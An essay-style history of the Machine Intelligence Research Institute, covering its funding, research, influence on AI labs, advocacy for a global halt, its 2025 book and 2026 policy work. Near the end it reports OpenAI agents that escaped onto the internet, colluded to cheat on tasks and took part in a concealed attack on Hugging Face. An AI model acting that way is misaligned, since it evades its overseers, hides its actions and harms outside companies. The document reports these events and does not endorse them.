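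Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided on $500,000 instead. It thought its judgement of the research could be mistaken and that MIRI's new work on machine learning might turn out better. It also expected the grant to increase the number and variety of people working on the problem. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

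The grant was also partly a reward for past work. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having written about the alignment problem so early, and Open Philanthropy credited it with helping other researchers and organisations get started. In 2012 Karnofsky had written that being the only organisation working on a cause was not a good reason to support it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, his grantmaking organisation, cited the shortage of people and organisations working on AI risk as part of its case for giving. He had moved some way towards MIRI's view of what a funder should pay for, but MIRI received only a third of the yearly sum it might have had.

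### "Logical Induction" and the grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy said it would probably renew the grant after one year but would review it more closely after two. By then it would want a stronger case for the theoretical work, impressive results from the machine-learning work, or some other new benefit.

In July 2017 MIRI said it would do relatively little machine-learning work over the next year, because Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor had left and Andrew Critch was on leave. Taylor had been the only researcher on staff with much practical experience of machine learning. The same month Dewey published his own assessment of MIRI's theoretical approach and explained why he found other approaches more promising, such as having AI systems learn from humans how to reason.

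MIRI's theoretical work was better received. Its confidential fifth result became the paper "Logical Induction", published in September 2016. The paper describes a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. The probabilities behave like prices in a betting market, and no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited money by betting against them. A machine-learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy considered outstanding gave the paper a "very positive review".

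According to Timelines, Open Philanthropy cited that review when it raised its support to $1.25 million a year in October 2017. Its other reason was that it had made more grants in the field by then, so funding MIRI would look less like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

One favourable reviewer is weak support for so large an increase in funding. But the paper's reception counted against the sceptics' first impression, which they had formed without an outside opinion on the result MIRI thought most impressive. It also suggested that MIRI had been too pessimistic about whether outsiders could see merit in its work, since at least one did. It was weaker evidence of whether theorems of this kind would ever make a real AI system safer.

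MIRI defended the value of its research in its December 2017 appeal. It argued that most kinds of advanced AI probably could not be aligned after they were built without delays of several years, so developers would have to start with designs they understood well. In MIRI's view, nobody yet knew enough to tell them which designs to choose. MIRI looked for gaps in existing theories of reasoning and decision-making to reduce its own confusion, and hoped to pass on what it learned to the leading developers. On this view, papers were only one sign of progress towards the main goal of better understanding, which is much harder for a funder to inspect.

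### The unpublished research

Judging the value of MIRI's research became harder still in November 2018, when it stopped publishing most of its new work. Soares said that real progress in understanding how intelligence works might help other people build dangerous AI sooner. He also said that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to worry about which ideas were safe to share, and would spend less time writing for outsiders.

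These reasons for secrecy are sensible if the research is as powerful as MIRI hoped, but if it is not, secrecy prevents the criticism that might have shown this. Karnofsky had already complained in 2012 that the institute received too little criticism.

MIRI still published some work. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant had just published "Embedded Agency", a long series on the problems of describing a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. Kmett, whom MIRI had hired that August, also kept publishing. He told readers of a programming forum that he would feel more pressure to do good work, because people might judge the whole organisation by what he published.

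The policy's effect on donors is difficult to measure. The 2018 fundraiser began four days after the announcement and attracted 348 donors, compared with a little over 300 the year before. In 2019 the number fell to about 260. MIRI suggested several causes for its weaker fundraising, including the policy, and there is no way to separate their effects.

Another rough measure is how often academic work mentioned the institute. On Google Scholar, its new name appears in 29 works from 2013, 128 from 2017 and 138 from 2020. Mentions multiplied after the institute turned to mathematics, then levelled off. They show that MIRI had become better known among scholars, though some may have been critical and many may have had nothing to do with its theorems.

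With less research to read, funders had to rely more on their opinion of the people at MIRI. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, gave MIRI $50,000. Oliver Habryka, who led the investigation, cited his generally positive impression of MIRI as one reason. Open Philanthropy had a committee set the amounts of its 2019 and 2020 grants to MIRI. The same committee set the amounts for 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

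The institute's history gives some support to funding people before they have results. Its early writing and conversations helped turn Open Philanthropy, one of its most careful critics, into a major funder of work on AI risk. But that early work cost little, and most of the institute's spending came much later. Its record as a pioneer is therefore a good argument for the early donations but a much weaker one for the later millions, for which the case rested mainly on the research.

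### MIRI's own verdict

MIRI left much of the research it began in 2017 unpublished, so outsiders had to rely on MIRI's own account of both the work's promise and the slow progress that MIRI admitted in December 2020. That admission did not prove the reviewers of 2016 right, because they had judged the older, public programme. Garrabrant was still producing new theory of that kind, including "Cartesian frames" in 2020 and "finite factored sets" in 2021.

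In late 2021, MIRI tried a more practical experiment, the Visible Thoughts Project. It offered $200,000 for a collection of interactive stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, and another $1 million to make the collection ten times as large. MIRI wanted to train language models to show their thinking, so that people could understand the models better. The project suffered delays and attracted little interest, and MIRI closed it in May 2024.

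In October 2023 MIRI announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. In June 2024 its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to work independently.

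## The dispute over whether its influence has done good

Even people who think little of the institute's theorems mostly agree that it influenced what others did. Supporters credit it with raising a danger that few scientists would discuss and with drawing people and donors to the problem. Critics say it also helped start the race to build advanced AI, which it now wants governments to stop.

Supporters can point to many examples of MIRI's influence. Yudkowsky's work influenced Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the argument to a wide readership, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook discusses his proposals for Friendly AI. Open Philanthropy took up the cause partly because of its conversations with MIRI. Alton goes further in *The end is nigh* and calls Yudkowsky a key thinker behind effective altruism and its founders. This overstates his influence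 on the founders, whose first cause was global poverty, but is fair about the movement's later interest in AI.

Supporters also value MIRI's bluntness. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). MIRI had been giving the public much the same warning for years, and had put the probability far higher.

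### DeepMind, OpenAI and the charge of starting the race

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had only just founded DeepMind when they spoke at the Singularity Summit of 2010. They needed money, and Yudkowsky helped introduce them to Peter Thiel, the Summit's main backer. At a party at Thiel's home, Hassabis deliberately brought up chess, which he knew Thiel loved, and talked about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to a meeting the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider.

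Jaan Tallinn, the institute's other major donor of the period, also invested in DeepMind, though later and less than people sometimes assume. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said he missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

The best-known version of the charge came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable, and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. He meant this as praise, with some teasing, and suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Altman's account is good evidence of his own reasons for starting OpenAI, but weaker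 evidence about DeepMind, where he had no part.

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had wrecked humanity's chances of survival. In his view, people working on AI had begun to cooperate, and the launch made them compete over who would own the technology. He blamed Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, rather than the institute's own writing.

Hassabis told the *New York Times* that he had been preparing for a year to meet Thiel, so without the institute he would probably have found another way to reach him, or another investor. But there were few investors to choose from. Altman has said that it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", when people were afraid even to talk to him about it, according to Fortune (2025). Finding an investor would have been harder still in 2010, so the introduction may have saved DeepMind a year or more.

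The institute contributed very little to the underlying technology. The breakthrough in deep learning came in 2012 from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, and Google was already building a team of its own. Large companies would have pursued neural networks whether or not Hassabis had met Thiel. The institute's influence on OpenAI is harder to judge, because OpenAI's founders were reacting partly to Google's purchase of DeepMind and partly to fears about superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had spread. The institute probably brought the race forward somewhat and affected who led it, but did not cause it.

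Yudkowsky has used similar reasoning. In 2022 he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off from building a superintelligence, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. If two leading companies would delay superintelligence by only a year by withdrawing, the early help that one of them received cannot have hastened it by many years. This argument is weaker for 2010, when DeepMind had few competitors. The same reasoning also reduces the credit due to the institute, because Bostrom or Russell might have raised the alarm without it, though probably later.

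Thiel came to think that the people he had funded had turned against technology, which is nearly the opposite of the charge that the institute sped up AI development. In a lecture on 15 September 2025, he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples. The *Washington Post* obtained the recordings, and Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* pointed out that Thiel had helped to launch Yudkowsky's career.

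Thiel is right that the institute changed direction, but wrong to say "all science". MIRI wants to halt one line of technology, and its proposals would leave existing AI products in use. Thiel is also not a neutral judge, because he has large investments in technology companies.

### Working life in and around MIRI

A different criticism concerns the institute's effect on its own people. In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI until 2017, wrote on LessWrong about her time in and around MIRI and CFAR. A former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation, had just described serious psychological harm there. Taylor thought much of what people found disturbing about Leverage had also happened around MIRI.

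Taylor wrote that MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer gave away a secret project. If she is right, the secrecy began well over a year before MIRI announced its policy in November 2018. She also described pressure to agree that general AI was coming soon, and warnings that talking openly about AI could endanger the world. She had a psychotic episode later in 2017 and thought this atmosphere had contributed to it.

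Colleagues disagreed about what to conclude. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate whom MIRI funded but did not employ, sympathised with Taylor but doubted the comparison with Leverage. She thought alignment research is hard on people's mental health wherever they do it, because they live with the prospect of catastrophe and a heavy sense of responsibility. In another prominent reply, a commenter blamed a social circle around the institute rather than MIRI as an employer. An anonymous commenter made harsher claims about CFAR, which a long-serving CFAR staff member called wildly incorrect.

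These are a few people's recollections, and no outside investigator has tested them. But if the belief that everyone may soon die is itself a strain, as Kosoy concedes in that defence, an organisation that spreads it has some duty to look after the people who take it most seriously.

In 2025 the Associated Press and other large news organisations covered the Zizians, a small group linked to several killings. Their reports connected the group with MIRI through the rationalist community, where some members had met, and through a protest that some members held against MIRI and CFAR in 2019. The group had therefore turned against MIRI well before the killings.

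### From "Death with Dignity" to a global halt

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The date allowed readers to take it as a joke, but his pessimism was real. He thought survival so unlikely that people would despair if they asked whether their work would save the world. He suggested they ask instead how much it improved the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On this scale every doubling of the odds counts the same, whether from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 or from 1:10 to 2:10, so useful work still counts when the outlook is terrible.

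One reader wrote that the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, while another thought it would make nobody happier or more productive.

A year later Yudkowsky took the message to the general public. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he replied in *Time* magazine that this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. A reporter asked about the article in the White House press room. Even some sympathisers noticed that it gave opponents an easy line to quote.

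In its January 2024 strategy, MIRI kept its goal of a safe transition to a world with smarter-than-human AI. But it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, so it planned instead to press for an international agreement to stop progress towards such AI until scientists understood it much better.

MIRI now has a communications team to spread the warning and a technical governance team to figure out how a halt could work. The governance team began with broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for advanced AI. It compared four ways governments might respond to AI that is about to overtake people, and thought that all except a global halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

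The team's main product is a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the computation used to train an AI system and ban research that could lead to a superintelligence. Because the members would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check what the chips were being used for. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that better training methods could make limits on computation less effective.

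That last weakness is serious because if developers learn to build equally capable systems with less computation, the limits have to keep falling and inspectors have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The ban on research is meant to slow that progress, but research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

### The book and its critics

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025 and reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. People on both the political left and right endorsed it, including the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Ben Bernanke also praised it. The *New York Times* profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) called Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher".

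MIRI described journalists' reactions as "often polarized", with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. *The New Yorker* listed it among the best books of the year. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) was more mixed. The reviewer recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and that history is full of predicted catastrophes that never came. But the reviewer added that someone can be overconfident and "a serial doom-monger" and still be right.

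Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence, but that Yudkowsky and Soares relied on theory, parables and analogies instead. All three critics work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human labour, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute. Their complaint is still fair, since nobody has observed a superintelligence and the case has to rest on reasoning from weaker systems.

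Objections from people who share MIRI's worry are harder to attribute to self-interest. Paul Christiano, who had reviewed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy, set out his disagreements with Yudkowsky in 2022. Yudkowsky stresses that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, because a failure would kill them. Christiano agreed that some failures could be final, but he thought researchers could learn a great deal from earlier, safer ones. He also thought weaker AI systems might do much of the alignment research before anyone built one able to take over.

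Much depends on how quickly AI improves. If it passes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within weeks, there is little time to learn from mistakes or to use AI helpers. If that takes several years, Christiano's hope is more reasonable. Some researchers also question the last step of the book's argument, from takeover to extinction. An AI that controlled the world could keep people alive using very little of its resources, and might do so out of slight kindness or as part of a bargain. That future could still be dreadful, but it would not be the extinction the book predicts.

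*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* maintains that its title is no exaggeration and follows directly from present knowledge. Soares has compared his confidence to that of someone watching an amateur play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The spectator knows who will win but cannot name the piece that will deliver checkmate. The comparison addresses the demand for a detailed story of how AI would defeat humanity, but not Christiano's doubt that AI systems must become humanity's opponents.

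MIRI's certainty may also make it harder to win allies. If AI systems grow much more capable without a disaster, people may dismiss every warning about AI, not only MIRI's. Talk of force adds to the difficulty. In October 2026 Gioino reported Soares as saying that he could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if the centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. Less than a year earlier, a committee of Canada's House of Commons had invited Bourgon to testify. MIRI holds that softer language would misstate its beliefs, and that a danger this large justifies the measures countries already use against nuclear weapons.

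*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's first anniversary by describing a year in which AI agents had learned to do hours of programming alone and Anthropic's Mythos model had reached the hacking ability of a nation state. It focused most on agents at OpenAI that had escaped onto the internet, cooperated to cheat on their tasks and hacked other companies.

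The best-known case was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, and many tried to hide what they had done. This supports the book's claim that AI systems can act against their makers' wishes in ways that nobody planned. It is weaker evidence that people cannot stop such systems, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own tests (Fortune, 2026).

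### Attention and policy in 2026

MIRI has won attention. Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares have had millions of views. According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), the book was available in seven other languages by June 2026. That spring Soares debated AI on a panel chaired by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended the evening by supporting a treaty against superintelligence. MIRI also published an opinion article in *The Hill* and started a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which covers jobs, privacy and other subjects to reach readers who do not yet worry about extinction.

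Editors now treat MIRI's view as one side of a public argument. For example, the news site Zeteo planned a pair of essays on whether AI could kill everyone. It published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) and announced a reply by the technology critic Paris Marx for the next day.

It is less clear whether any of this has changed people's minds. At the end of 2025 MIRI still wanted to hire someone to measure which of its arguments worked. It has since cited a survey of views before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard, but people who choose to attend such a talk don't represent the public well.

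The effect on policy appears smaller still. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, who held an online forum on the danger on 30 April but said there that the Senate had had "no serious discussion about this existential threat". MIRI's staff have also advised on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and Scher was invited to speak to scientific advisers of the UN Secretary-General. MIRI wrote in 2025 that it "remains to be seen" how far such openings to policymakers would lead to action, and no government has agreed to the halt MIRI wants.

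The press found more immediate causes than MIRI's influence for the calls from inside the AI companies in 2026, though these might look like MIRI's greatest success. In July more than a thousand employees asked for government help in slowing AI development, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies and countries to "pace" it together. Fortune linked the employees' letter to the alarm over Hugging Face. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) traced the September alarm largely to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's proposal, which emphasises outside observers, is also much milder than a global halt.

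Hubinger, who publicly supported Coxon and put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, had worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic. Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning. Soares advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead of leaving, but later told an interviewer that he was "super glad" Coxon had ignored the advice.
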